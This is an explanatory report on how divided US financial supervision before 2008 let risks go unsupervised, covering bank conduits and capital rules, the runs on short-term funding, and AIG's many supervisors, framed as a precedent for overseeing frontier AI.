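# Risks that fell between US financial regulators before the 2008 crisis, and what they teach about overseeing frontier AI

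## Who supervised American finance before 2008, and how can a risk go unsupervised?

The financial crisis of 2007–2008 was the worst in the United States in more than 75 years. It began when people with weak credit defaulted on home loans, spread through the securities that banks had made out of those loans, and led the federal government to commit trillions of dollars to keep financial firms and markets working. Almost a dozen federal agencies, numerous industry bodies and hundreds of state agencies shared the job of supervising those firms, according to *Financial Regulation* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A common explanation of the crisis is that dividing the job this way let large risks grow between agencies, where nobody was responsible for stopping them. Whether this is right also matters for AI, because the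 companies that train the most capable models, the companies that rent them computers and the organisations that use the models also answer to different public bodies, which makes 2008 an obvious precedent.

A supervisor is a public body that examines individual firms and can order them to change. The same body is a regulator when it writes rules. Systemic risk is the risk that the failure of one firm or market spreads and disables the wider system.

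### The agencies

Congress built the American system of financial regulation piecemeal, mostly by adding an agency after each disaster and leaving the older ones in place. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) dates from 1863, when the government needed to finance the Civil War and wanted a single currency. The Federal Reserve followed in 1913, after a string of banking panics. Congress created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in 1933 after bank failures in the Great Depression, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934 after the stock market crash of 1929. It added the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 1989, during a crisis in which more than 1,000 thrifts (savings institutions that mainly make home loans) failed between 1980 and 1990, at a cost of about $100 billion to the deposit insurance funds. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission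 (CFTC) grew out of an office of the Department of Agriculture that watched grain futures. Insurance regulation stayed with the states because Congress passed a law in 1945 to keep it there, after a Supreme Court decision had opened the way to federal regulation.

The table lists the main bodies as they stood in 2006. The counts are for 2005 and come from GAO's *Financial Market Regulation* (2007), a review of how three of these agencies supervised whole financial groups.

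| Agency | Whom it supervised | What it had to protect | Where its money came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | 907 state-chartered banks that had joined the Federal Reserve System; 5,154 bank holding companies (companies that own banks) | The soundness of banks and the stability of financial markets, alongside its work as central bank | Income from the government securities it held |
| OCC | 1,933 national banks | The soundness of national banks | Fees from those banks |
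| FDIC | 5,245 state-chartered institutions outside the Federal Reserve System; a backup role at every other bank with insured deposits | Depositors and the deposit insurance fund | Insurance premiums from banks |
| OTS | 866 thrifts; 476 companies that owned thrifts | The soundness of thrifts | Assessments on the firms it supervised |
| SEC | About 6,300 securities brokers and dealers, together with industry bodies; from 2004, five investment banking groups that volunteered | Investors and the fairness of markets | Money voted by Congress |
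| CFTC | Futures exchanges and the firms that trade on them | The integrity of futures markets | Money voted by Congress |
| State banking departments | State-chartered banks, jointly with the Federal Reserve or the FDIC; mortgage brokers and lenders outside banking groups | The soundness of state banks; consumers | In most states, fees from banks |
| State insurance departments | 8,794 insurers | Policyholders | Varied by state, largely fees and assessments on insurers |

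A bank's charter, the licence under which it operates, determined which agencies examined it. The OCC alone examined national banks, while state examiners generally took turns with the Federal Reserve or the FDIC at state-chartered banks. Banks could choose and change their charters, and several agencies were funded by fees from the firms that chose them, while the FDIC bore the cost when a bank failed, as Mullin notes in *Shopping for Bank Regulators* (2019).

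GAO lists four broad aims of financial regulation: protecting consumers, keeping markets honest, keeping individual institutions sound, and keeping the financial system stable. The statutes typically did not tie an agency's powers to any of these aims, and the agencies ranked them differently. Stability was the least clearly assigned. The Federal Reserve could lend to troubled institutions in an emergency, and its strategic plan listed stable financial markets among its objectives, but no regulator had the task of assessing risk across the entire financial system.

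### Parents and subsidiaries

A large financial group is made up of separate companies. For example, a parent company might own a national bank, a securities broker, an insurer, and a fourth company that trades derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other asset or event) and needs no licence to do so. The OCC examines the bank, the SEC examines the broker, and a state department examines the insurer. Each is a functional regulator, which supervises one kind of business and has little authority over the group's other companies. The derivatives company has no functional regulator. The only body that might examine it is the consolidated supervisor, which is responsible for the group as a whole.

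Three agencies did this work in 2006. The Federal Reserve supervised groups that owned a bank, the OTS supervised groups that owned a thrift but no bank, and the SEC supervised the five investment banking groups that had opted in. The Federal Reserve supervised large, complex groups much more closely than small, simple ones. It kept dedicated teams in continuous contact with managers at the 21 largest and most complex banking groups, which held 62 percent of American banking assets. An official GAO interviewed said it spent about two and a half hours a year on each of its 4,325 small and simple holding companies.

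The case for consolidated supervision is that an agency responsible for a single legal entity sees only that company's books, which may not show where the wider group is taking its risks. By the 2000s many such groups managed risk centrally, with one set of managers watching lending, trading and funding across every subsidiary.

Congress had made these families easier to form. Since 1933 the law had kept commercial banking (deposits and loans) apart from investment banking (dealing in and issuing securities). The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 allowed a single parent company to own banks, securities firms and insurers, but left each business with its functional regulator. The Act required the Federal Reserve and the OTS, as consolidated supervisors, to use other agencies' examination reports on banks "to the fullest extent possible", and to defer to the functional regulators' examinations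 of brokers and insurers except in circumstances it listed.

*Statement of Michael E. Finn* (Finn, 2010), testimony by a regional director of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) to the panel that oversaw the federal rescues, describes the limits on the agency's supervision of an insurer inside a thrift-owning group. OTS examiners began with the insurer's public disclosures, its audited accounts and the reports it had already filed with its state supervisor. They could question the insurer directly only if the state could not supply the answer and they needed the information for one of three purposes: assessing a material risk to the thrift or the holding company, checking compliance with a federal law that the OTS had specific authority to enforce, or assessing the systems for controlling risks that might threaten the thrift.

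There were decent reasons for this division of duties. The industry avoided duplicate examinations, and no agency had to become expert in everything. In 2007 the OTS had one insurance specialist, although 37 of the groups it supervised were mainly insurance businesses. The Federal Reserve had several insurance specialists but supervised only one such group, and the two agencies had no regular way of sharing staff. If the OTS had insisted on examining insurers itself, it would probably have done so badly. But the division also meant that the consolidated supervisor knew about the licensed parts of a group largely at second hand.

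Finn's testimony may overstate how tightly the Act restricted supervisors, and he was defending his agency's record when he gave it. A "material risk" to the holding company is a broad basis for asking questions. The restrictions also covered only licensed subsidiaries, so nothing in this part of the Act would have kept a consolidated supervisor away from the unlicensed derivatives company in the example above.

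A second push towards consolidated supervision came from Europe. The European Union's Financial Conglomerates Directive of 2002, which took effect in 2005, required every financial conglomerate operating in the EU to have a consolidated supervisor. A group with its headquarters outside the EU could rely on its home supervisor only if a designated supervisor from a member state judged the home supervision equivalent to the EU's. ProPublica's *Was AIG Watchdog Not Up To The Job?* traces the worry behind the rule to the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which collapsed in 1991 after secret offshore dealings that its Luxembourg supervisors admitted they had known nothing about.

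That judgement mattered a great deal to American groups. Without an accepted supervisor at home, the insurance group AIG would have had to set up a new holding company in Europe to keep doing business there, according to C. K. Lee, who ran the OTS unit for large international groups. It might also have faced direct examination by an agency such as Britain's Financial Services Authority. No American agency supervised the parent companies of the big investment banks in the way the directive required, and the SEC set up its voluntary programme in 2004 partly to provide that supervision.

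European supervisors accepted the Federal Reserve as supervisor for six groups, the SEC for five and the OTS for three, including AIG. They accepted the OTS even though a European committee had remarked in 2004 that it set no capital standard for holding companies. To earn this acceptance, the OTS issued new examination guidance in 2003 and added Lee's unit in 2004. But the European decision gave it no new powers, as Finn stressed, and its limits under American law stayed the same. An American group could therefore avoid direct scrutiny by a European supervisor even though no American supervisor had gained a new way to stop it from doing something dangerous.

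By early 2007, AIG and the five investment banks all had a consolidated supervisor that a European government had approved. Three of the investment banks had two, the SEC and the OTS, because they also owned thrifts, and the two agencies had not yet met to settle which was responsible for what. GAO reported in March 2007 that all three agencies were generally meeting the criteria for comprehensive, consolidated supervision, though it wanted clearer objectives and better cooperation. Within eighteen months the government was rescuing AIG. The problems in these groups did not arise because they lacked an assigned supervisor.

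### Capital, liquidity and runs

A simple balance sheet can show most of what supervisors worry about in a financial firm. Suppose a firm owns $90 million of mortgages and $10 million of cash. It has borrowed $95 million of this from lenders who can demand repayment at a day's notice, and the other $5 million belongs to its owners.

| $ million | At the start | After lenders withdraw 20 | After they withdraw 20 more |
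|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mortgages | 90 | 77.5 | 52.5 |
| Owed to short-term lenders | 95 | 75 | 55 |
| Capital | 5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

The owners' $5 million is the firm's capital, which absorbs losses before the lenders lose anything. Leverage is the ratio of assets to capital, here 100 to 5, or 20. The firm is solvent as long as its assets are worth more than its debts. If homeowners default and the mortgages lose $3 million of their value, capital falls to $2 million and the lenders are still safe. A $6 million loss would make the firm insolvent. A capital requirement sets the minimum share of assets that must come from owners' money, to make insolvency less likely.

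Liquidity, by contrast, is the ability to pay what falls due today. This firm owes $95 million on demand and has $10 million in cash, which is enough on a normal day, when most lenders leave their money in place. Now suppose that every homeowner keeps paying, but a rumour spreads and lenders ask for $20 million. The firm pays out its cash and has to raise another $10 million by selling mortgages quickly. If buyers will pay only 80 cents on the dollar, it must sell $12.5 million of mortgages, and the $2.5 million loss wipes out half its capital. A second withdrawal of $20 million forces it to sell another $25 million of mortgages and leaves it insolvent.

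This is a run, and each lender who caused it acted sensibly. Those who left early got all their money back, while those who stayed are owed $55 million by a firm whose mortgages would sell for $42 million at the current price. Banks have two public protections that reduce this risk. Deposit insurance removes most depositors' reason to hurry, and a central bank that lends against sound mortgages removes the need to sell them cheaply. A firm that borrows short and lends long without those protections is exposed to the kind of run the table shows.

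Finn told the oversight panel that AIG's crisis came from liquidity problems, not from a lack of capital. Accounts of 2008 often draw this distinction, but the two problems are connected, because a firm short of cash has to sell assets, and forced sales reduce its capital.

In the years before the crisis, many of these mortgages had become securities. To make a mortgage-backed security, a bank puts a few thousand home loans into a separate legal entity, which sells bonds to investors and pays them out of the homeowners' monthly payments. The bonds usually come in layers. For example, the bottom layer might take the first 5 percent of losses on the pool, the middle layer the next 15 percent, and the top layer anything beyond that. If the pool loses 12 percent, the bottom layer is worthless, the middle layer has lost nearly half its value, and the top layer has lost nothing. A collateralized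 debt obligation, or CDO, pools other debts, often the middle layers of many mortgage securities, and divides them into layers of its own. The top layer of a CDO looks very safe if the underlying pools go bad at different times. If house prices fall everywhere and every pool loses 20 percent at once, all the middle layers are wiped out, and so is the top layer of the CDO, even though four-fifths of the mortgage money is still there.

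### How a risk can lack an owner

If nearly every large group had a supervisor, "unsupervised" must mean something more specific than having no supervisor. The categories below are this report's own, not a standard set, and a single case can fit several of them.

The most obvious gap occurs when no supervisor has legal authority over an activity. The main example is derivatives that firms traded privately with one another, off exchanges. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 made clear that some of this trading could continue largely free of regulation, and GAO wrote in 2009 that many of these markets had no oversight at all. An agency might still examine a firm that traded these derivatives, but no agency supervised the market itself.

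A supervisor has a mismatched mandate when it has power but its duty is to protect something other than the financial system. The law on companies that owned thrifts is an example. Finn recounts that its purpose, from the first statute in 1959 onwards, was to stop a parent from harming its thrift. OTS examiners followed that purpose in their standard examination, asking, among other things, whether the thrift could "stand alone" if its parent collapsed. That was the right question for an agency that protects thrifts, but the answer could be yes while the parent, a hundred times larger, was heading for failure. The OTS director at the time objected that his agency examined holding companies more broadly and deeply than GAO acknowledged, and GAO agreed that it did so at three conglomerates. Federal Reserve guidance also described a diversified group's risks mainly in terms of their possible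 effects on its banks.

Sometimes supervisors have a divided view of a risk, where each sees only a part and nobody combines the parts. The near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 had been a warning of this problem. The fund had borrowed from many banks and securities firms. Supervisors examined the lenders one at a time and assumed that the lenders were limiting the fund's borrowing. They learned only from later examinations how weak the lenders' controls had been and how large the fund had grown as a result. The fund itself was unregulated, so the case is also an example of missing authority.

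Nine years later, some of the obstacles to combining what different regulators knew were still mundane. Bank supervisors were wary of giving information to the SEC because it was an enforcement agency, and they feared that banks would stop confiding in them. When the OTS invited the supervisors of one international group to a meeting in November 2006, the SEC did not attend, and senior SEC staff told GAO that they were unaware of any invitation.

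Regulator shopping differs from the others because the agency may have the power, the right duty and a full view. But a firm can pick its supervisor by choosing or changing its charter or legal structure, and an agency that depends on the firm's fees has a reason not to provoke it. A change of charter is not in itself evidence of anything improper, since a bank that operates in many states may prefer one national examiner to a dozen state ones. Showing that firms sought out lenient supervisors, or that supervisors relaxed to attract them, requires other evidence.

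These four gaps differ from a failure to act, in which a supervisor had the power, the duty and the information but did nothing. Congress can grant a missing power, rewrite a mandate, appoint someone to assess the whole or restrict changes of charter, but these remedies do not correct a supervisor's poor judgment.

A failure to act can be hard to distinguish from a mismatched mandate in a real case such as AIG. Lee told ProPublica that his team had sampled the derivatives contracts that later sank the company and knew that they could oblige AIG to hand over cash, but "missed the impact" of those terms. By his account alone, this was a failure to act. Finn answers that the law had never charged the OTS with protecting the financial system from AIG, which would make it a mismatched mandate. The two accounts are compatible, and how much weight each deserves depends on what the OTS could see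 and order at the time.

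## How did bank-like lending grow outside bank supervision?

By 2007, much American lending no longer passed through deposit-taking banks. Companies and households put spare cash into investment funds that worked much like bank accounts. The funds lent the cash for days or weeks to borrowers who used it to hold mortgages and other loans that would take years to repay. Funding long-term lending with short-term borrowing outside insured banks is called shadow banking. It is as open to runs as ordinary banking but lacks the public protections that banks have.

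*Shadow Banking* (Pozsar, Adrian and colleagues, 2013), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put the shadow banking system's gross liabilities at nearly $22 trillion in June 2007, against about $14 trillion for traditional banks. The larger figure adds up the liabilities at every step of the lending chain, so $100 of mortgages can appear once as mortgage bonds, again as the short-term debt of a company that bought the bonds, and a third time as shares in the fund that bought the debt. It also includes the bonds of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies, which investors expected the Treasury to back. *Shadow Banking* presents the figure as a measure of the size of the system's balance sheets, and warns against reading it as the amount of credit that reached borrowers.

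### From a mortgage to a money market fund

Suppose an independent mortgage company in California makes a $200,000 mortgage loan in 2006 to a buyer with poor credit. The company has no depositors, so it borrows the $200,000 and sells the loan as soon as it can. An investment bank buys the loan, pools it with a few thousand others and issues layered bonds against the pool.

A conduit, a company that exists only to hold such assets, then buys some of the top-layer bonds. A sponsor, usually a large bank, sets up and manages the conduit. The conduit pays for the bonds by selling asset-backed commercial paper, which is a short-term IOU backed by the conduit's assets. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) studied almost every conduit that operated before the crisis and found that the assets typically ran for three to five years, while most of the paper ran for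 30 days or less. Conduits therefore had to keep selling new paper to repay the old.

Finally, the paper goes to a money market fund, which is a mutual fund that holds short-term debt and aims to pay investors exactly one dollar per share on any day they ask. A company treasurer treats those shares as cash, even though a risky thirty-year loan supports them.

| Link in the chain | Who supervised it | What the supervisor did not have to examine |
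|---|---|---|
| Independent mortgage lender | State banking department | Whether the eventual owners of the loan could absorb losses on it |
| Investment bank that issued the bonds | SEC | Whether the loans were sound, as long as investors received accurate information about them |
| Conduit | Nobody | There was no examination of the conduit as a firm |
| Bank that sponsored the conduit | OCC, or a state department with the Federal Reserve or the FDIC | Nothing was off limits, but the capital rules counted little of the bank's promise to support the conduit |
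| Money market fund | SEC | What would happen to borrowers if many funds stopped lending at once |

The Federal Reserve, as well as the state departments, had power over mortgage lending. It could have set lending standards for mortgages across the country, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official panel that investigated the crisis, called its failure to do so the prime example of inaction.

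Many chains were longer than this one. Pozsar and colleagues divide the process into seven steps, which include storing loans until there are enough to pool, storing the resulting bonds, and repackaging those bonds into collateralized debt obligations. Car loans and credit card debts usually went through three steps, while low-quality mortgages went through seven or more because worse loans needed more repackaging before a cautious fund could buy them.

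A large banking group could carry out most of the steps itself, using a different subsidiary for each. Only its bank subsidiary had insured deposits and could borrow from the Federal Reserve, so that subsidiary backed the others with promises to lend. Investment banks lacked a bank of that size and typically left the conduits that stored loans to groups that had one. Shadow banking was therefore less separate from ordinary banking than its name suggests, because its safety depended on promises from banks. Federal agencies regularly examined those banks and decided how much capital had to back the promises.

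### What $100 of loans cost in capital

American banks had to hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets. An ordinary business loan had a risk weight of 100 percent, so it counted at its full value, while a security with the top credit rating, AAA, counted at 20 percent. Because a promise to lend was not yet an asset, the rules first multiplied the amount promised by a "credit conversion factor". The capital required for the promise was that amount times the conversion factor, times the risk weight, times 8 percent.

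A bank could support a conduit in two main ways. Under a credit guarantee, it repaid maturing paper whatever had happened to the conduit's assets. Supervisors required as much capital for this as if the bank owned the assets. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank repaid the paper only if the assets were not in default. Supervisors regarded this as covering a temporary shortage of cash at a conduit with sound assets. Until 2004, they required no capital for it if the commitment lasted a year or less.

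The conversion factors in the table come from *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004), a rule that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued jointly with the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OTS.

| How the bank carries $100 of assets | Conversion factor | Capital if the assets are ordinary loans | Capital if they are AAA securities |
|---|---|---|---|
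| On its own balance sheet | Not needed | $8.00 | $1.60 |
| In a conduit, with a liquidity guarantee of one year or less, before the rule | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| The same, as the agencies proposed in 2003 | 20% | $1.60 | $0.32 |
| The same, under the final rule | 10% | $0.80 | $0.16 |
| In a conduit, with a liquidity guarantee of more than one year | 50% | $4.00 | $0.80 |
| In a conduit, with a guarantee that fails the rule's tests of asset quality | Generally 100% | $8.00 | $1.60 |

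Moving $100 of loans from the first row to the fourth cut the capital requirement by 90 percent. In practice, the saving was often a little smaller, because many conduits also had a credit guarantee covering the first 5 or 10 percent of losses across the whole programme. If the same bank provided that guarantee on 10 percent of the assets, it held full capital against $10 (80 cents) and one-tenth of full capital against the other $90 (72 cents). The total, $1.52, was still less than a fifth of the capital required for loans on its own books.

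The Federal Reserve Board (2004) announced the rule that July. It introduced a capital requirement for short-term liquidity guarantees, which previously had none, but it also settled in the banks' favour the larger question of whether their conduits' assets counted in the capital calculation. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 with much of its debt hidden in separate entities, the body that writes American accounting standards required many sponsors to put their conduits on their own balance sheets. Without a change in the capital rules, those banks would have moved from the second row of the table to the first. The agencies let them leave the conduits' assets out of the calculation, at first temporarily and then permanently. American Banker's *Eligible liquidity to draw 10% risk weight in final rules* reported that some in the market saw the temporary version as a "relief package"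 for the conduit industry.

Banks still had to meet a second test, the leverage ratio. It compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights, so the assets of a conduit on the bank's balance sheet would count in full. One commenter asked the agencies to exempt conduits from this test as well, and they refused.

The accounting standard put a conduit on the books of whoever bore most of its expected losses, and banks used this rule to keep conduits off their own books. Historical default rates were so low that the expected losses were tiny, and a bank could transfer them to an outside investor by selling a small note. An industry estimate cited by Acharya and colleagues put these notes at 0.1 percent of conduit assets, so for every $100 in the conduit, an outsider took on about 10 cents of expected loss and the bank stayed exposed to any losses beyond that. Citibank restructured two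 large conduits with $93 billion of commercial paper in this way and kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

### What the agencies knew in 2004

In the rule's preamble, the agencies said they excluded the conduits' assets because sponsors "generally face limited risk exposure" to them. But a few pages later, they explained why banks needed to hold some capital against liquidity guarantees. A bank might have to buy a conduit's assets at the first sign of trouble and bear the losses, however short its commitment. The agencies also believed that banks buying rated assets under these guarantees mostly paid more than the market price, which they called equivalent to protecting the investors against credit losses.

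The supervisors understood how a liquidity guarantee could turn into a credit guarantee, so they added a test of asset quality. A guarantee qualified for the low conversion factor only if the bank could not use it to fund assets rated below investment grade or loans more than 90 days overdue. They had first proposed a limit of 60 days but raised it after five commenters objected.

Such a test would have reacted too late, because ratings and overdue payments change slowly, while half of the outstanding commercial paper matured within 28 days. Suppose investors lose confidence in a conduit's bonds in August. By September, most of the investors have been repaid and the bank has bought the bonds at full price, but the rating agencies may not downgrade the bonds until winter. The test would have stopped the bank from bailing out investors only if they had waited for the downgrade, which they had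 no reason to do.

The agencies received thirteen comment letters on the temporary rule and the proposal. All who commented on the exclusion supported it. Seven commenters said a 20 percent conversion factor was too high because banks had lost so little on short-term guarantees, and six of them suggested 5 to 10 percent. One warned that the factor would put American banks at a disadvantage against foreign ones. The agencies generally agreed and settled on 10 percent, which they had found in their own examinations to be closer to the capital that banks set aside internally.

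The letters are consistent with the industry getting what it asked for, but the agencies also turned down several requests. They would not let banks design their own tests of asset quality or apply the separate capital rules for trading positions to these guarantees. The second refusal was partly meant to limit what the agencies called regulatory capital arbitrage. I think the more damaging mistake was to treat a decade of low losses as evidence of what would happen in a system-wide run, and a regulator with no sympathy for banks could have made it too.

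### The run on commercial paper

Conduits had about $1.3 trillion of commercial paper outstanding in July 2007, twice as much as in early 2004. This paper was then the largest money market instrument in the United States, ahead of Treasury bills at about $940 billion. On 9 August, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds, saying it could no longer value the mortgage securities they held. Within a day, the gap between the interest rate conduits paid on overnight paper and the rate at which banks lent to one another rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points.

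Many lenders declined to renew. Acharya and colleagues report that outstanding paper fell to $833 billion by December, while Covitz, Liang and Suarez (2009), in *The Evolution of a Financial Crisis*, estimate that it shrank by $350 billion over the last five months of the year. The estimates do not match exactly, but on either one the market shrank by at least a quarter. Those who kept lending did so for shorter periods, and the average remaining life of the paper fell from 32 days to 15.

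The later version of the same study, Covitz, Liang and Suarez (2013), found that a third of the programmes suffered a run within weeks, and that the runs were related both to each programme's risks and to wider strains in the financial system. Investors therefore seem to have distinguished good conduits from bad to some extent, though they could not see much of what the conduits held and lost almost nothing by leaving.

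The strength of the sponsor's promise mattered as well. Some conduits had weaker support than a credit or liquidity guarantee. One weaker form let the conduit delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days, which gave its assets more time to default before the bank had to pay. Structured investment vehicles, another type of conduit, also issued longer-term debt that no bank had guaranteed. Acharya and colleagues compared the four types of support using records of 777,758 sales of paper. After 9 August, the outstanding paper of conduits with the two weaker types fell by about half relative to that of conduits with liquidity guarantees. Conduits with liquidity guarantees and those with credit guarantees held up equally well, so investors evidently saw little difference between the two, although liquidity guarantees carried a tenth of the capital requirement.

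### Who bore the conduits' losses

Securitization was supposed to move risk away from banks. To test whether it did, the same three economists checked whether each conduit that Moody's rated had repaid its investors by the end of 2008.

| Type of support | Paper outstanding in July 2007 | Share that defaulted by December 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity guarantee | $844 billion | 0% |
| Credit guarantee | $204 billion | 0% |
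| Repayment could be delayed | $243 billion | 7.4% |
| Structured investment vehicle | $104 billion | 16.6% |
| All conduits | $1,396 billion | 2.5% |

No holder of paper with a liquidity guarantee lost money through a default. The losses on the assets went back to the sponsors, mainly commercial banks. The authors estimate that sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion, while outside investors lost roughly $2 billion to $5 billion. These totals are much less certain than the default rates, because conduits did not publish their losses and the authors had to assume that the assets lost between 5 and 15 percent of their value. One bank that did report, State Street, lost about 23 percent before tax. Share prices are also consistent with sponsors bearing the losses. In the three days around 9 August, shares in a bank whose conduits were as large as its equity returned about 1.1 percentage points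 less than shares in a similar bank with no conduits. No such difference had appeared in the previous seven months.

The evidence that banks used conduits to save capital is good, though less conclusive. Among 126 large American and European banks, those with less equity relative to their total assets sponsored more paper with liquidity guarantees. They did not sponsor more paper with credit guarantees, which exposed them to almost the same risk but saved no capital. If thinly capitalised banks had simply liked conduits as an investment, they would probably have sponsored more of both. Spain and Portugal required full capital for conduit assets, and their banks sponsored no conduits. This is consistent with the same motive, but two countries are a small sample, and their banks may have had other reasons for staying away.

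The growth of conduits also tracked changes in the rules fairly closely. The market was flat from late 2001, when the accounting review began, until late 2004. Paper with liquidity guarantees from commercial banks then rose from $500 billion to $900 billion in under three years, while other large sponsors showed no similar shift towards these guarantees. American banks were probably responding to the end of a threat to make them hold full capital. They cannot have been responding to a lower requirement, since the rule had just raised it from zero. A housing boom was under way at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the growth the rule caused.

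By Acharya and colleagues' rough calculation, banks would not have set up conduits if they had been required to hold full capital against them. If equity costs a bank 5 percentage points more than short-term debt, holding 8 percent capital costs 0.4 percent of the assets each year. The two banks whose figures are used in the calculation earned only about 0.1 percent on their conduits, so a conduit with full capital would have lost money every year.

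That calculation assumes ordinary loans with a risk weight of 100 percent, but many of the largest conduits held AAA securities, which had a risk weight of 20 percent. Full capital for those securities was only 1.6 percent and would have cost about 0.08 percent a year, leaving a small profit. It would also have covered only $1.60 of losses on every $100, when actual losses were estimated at $5 to $15. Closing the conduit loophole while keeping the 20 percent risk weight would therefore have left the banks badly short of capital. The leverage ratio required the same capital whatever an asset's rating, so it would have been a stronger restraint, which helps explain why banks worked so hard to keep conduits off their balance sheets.

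### Repo and money market funds

Investment banks relied more on another kind of short-term borrowing, the repurchase agreement, or repo, which is a loan in the form of a sale. For example, a dealer sells a bond worth $100 for $98 and agrees to buy it back the next morning for slightly more than $98. The $2 difference, called the haircut, protects the lender if the dealer fails and the bond has to be sold. The dealer therefore needs only $2 of its own money to hold $100 of bonds. If lenders raise the haircut to 10 percent, the dealer must find another $8 or sell four-fifths of its bonds. Higher haircuts can therefore amount to a run on the repo market even if every lender keeps lending.

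Schroth, Suarez and Taylor date the run on repo from September 2007, about two months after investors began to leave commercial paper. Economists disagree about how much the run mattered. Gary Gorton and Andrew Metrick put it at the centre of the crisis. Arvind Krishnamurthy, Stefan Nagel and Dmitry Orlov later found that repo had funded less of the holdings of mortgage bonds and similar securities than this account implied.

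Securities dealers had about $2.5 trillion of repo in July 2007, nearly twice the total for conduits, but much of it financed government bonds that few lenders worried about. I therefore think the run on commercial paper did more damage to the funding of securitized loans, and that the danger from repo was concentrated in the firms that depended on it, including the big investment banks.

The third run came in September 2008, at the end of the chain. Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. The next day the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that held Lehman's debt, announced that its shares were worth 97 cents. Money market funds had no capital to absorb losses, so shareholders had a strong reason to withdraw before others did. Investors pulled out of other funds too, and within days the Treasury offered to guarantee the funds' shares.

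Pozsar and colleagues describe the public rescue as completely replacing the private guarantees. The Federal Reserve lent to companies that issued commercial paper, to securities dealers that relied on repo, and to investors buying asset-backed securities. It gave shadow banking the kind of protection it had long given banks, without first imposing the supervision that banks accept in return.

### What was out of reach and what supervisors had allowed

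Some of this lending was beyond the power of any American supervisor. No agency set haircuts across the whole repo market. Specialist finance firms outside banking sponsored $156 billion of conduit paper at the start of 2007 and bought their guarantees from others. Foreign sponsors were a much larger gap in American supervision. American institutions sponsored $492 billion of the $1,236 billion of conduit paper then outstanding, and none of the ten largest bank-sponsored conduits had an American sponsor, although many held American assets. British and German institutions sponsored about $400 billion. Supervisors in the foreign sponsors' home countries set their capital requirements, and most of those supervisors were also lenient toward conduits.

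The problem with money market funds was closer to a mismatched mandate. The SEC regulated the funds and limited the debt they could buy, to protect their shareholders. A fund that sold a conduit's commercial paper at the first bad news served that purpose. The SEC had no comparable duty to the borrowers who lost their funding when many funds did this at once.

The banks' own conduits are much harder to call a gap. Commercial banks sponsored about three-quarters of all conduit paper. In the United States, Citigroup, Bank of America and JP Morgan alone accounted for $181 billion, and Citigroup's conduits were slightly larger than its core regulatory capital. Federal agencies already examined these banks, had a duty to keep them sound, and could set the capital behind their guarantees. The number of agencies did not prevent action, since four of them agreed on a single rule. They expected it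 to affect about 18 banking organisations, so they did not have to track thousands of obscure firms. The agencies had enough authority and a fair understanding of the mechanism, but they badly underestimated how much could go wrong at once.

There is a good argument that the agencies were not reckless. Losses on these guarantees had been low for years, the assets had high ratings, and hardly anyone in 2004 expected house prices to fall across the whole country. But this does little to rebut the claim that divided supervision left no agency responsible for the conduits.

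### Non-bank finance today

Pozsar and colleagues expected shadow banking to outlive the crisis. Stricter capital and liquidity rules make lending more expensive for banks, which increases the reward for doing the same business elsewhere. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, estimates that institutions other than banks now hold roughly half of the world's financial assets. That figure includes pension funds, insurers and ordinary investment funds, most of which don't operate like conduits, so it is a poor measure of the danger of a run.

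The current dispute is over private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies and usually keep the loans. Defenders point out that most of these funds lock up their investors' money for years, which removes the main cause of a run. Critics worry about funds that offer regular withdrawals, and about banks that lend to private credit funds and so remain exposed to companies they no longer lend to directly. The second worry most resembles the situation in 2004. Bank supervisors can examine the banks' loans and credit lines to the funds and set how much capital banks must hold against them, even where they have no authority over the funds.

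## Who supervised AIG, and what did each supervisor see?

AIG ran out of cash in September 2008 because two of its businesses had bet on American mortgages, and other firms could demand cash from both at short notice. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products (AIGFP) had sold credit default swaps, promising for a fee to cover buyers' losses on collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). When those CDOs fell in price, AIGFP had to hand over cash as collateral. AIG's life insurers had lent out securities in return for cash and put much of that cash into mortgage bonds.

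More than 400 domestic and foreign regulators oversaw some part of AIG, according to *Securities Lending and the Untold Story in the Collapse of AIG* (Peirce 2014). The table lists the ones that mattered most.

| Supervisor | Whom it had to protect | What it could examine | What it found and did before the rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTS | AIG's thrift and its depositors | The whole group, though it had to rely on state reports about the insurers where it could | Criticised AIGFP's controls in 2006, called the swaps low-risk in July 2007, downgraded AIG in March 2008 |
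| Lead state insurance departments | Policyholders | 71 American insurers, and the parent only where it affected them | Noticed the mortgage bonds in 2006 and 2007, then pressed AIG to shrink securities lending |
| SEC | Investors | Brokers and investment advisers inside the group, and AIG's public accounts | Settled an accounting case with AIG in 2006 |
| Commission Bancaire (France) | Customers of AIG's French bank | Banque AIG, a subsidiary of AIGFP | Accepted the OTS as AIG's consolidated supervisor in January 2007 |
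| British authorities | Customers and markets in Britain | AIGFP's London office, but only where its trades affected Banque AIG | Left the rest to the OTS |

### How a small thrift brought in the OTS

AIG's thrift, AIG Federal Savings Bank, opened in 2000, a year after the OTS granted its charter. At the end of 2008 it had $1.27 billion in assets, or 0.14 percent of the group's total. But federal law treated any company that controlled a thrift, however small, as a thrift holding company. Because AIG owned a thrift and no commercial bank, the OTS became the consolidated supervisor of a group with about $1 trillion in assets.

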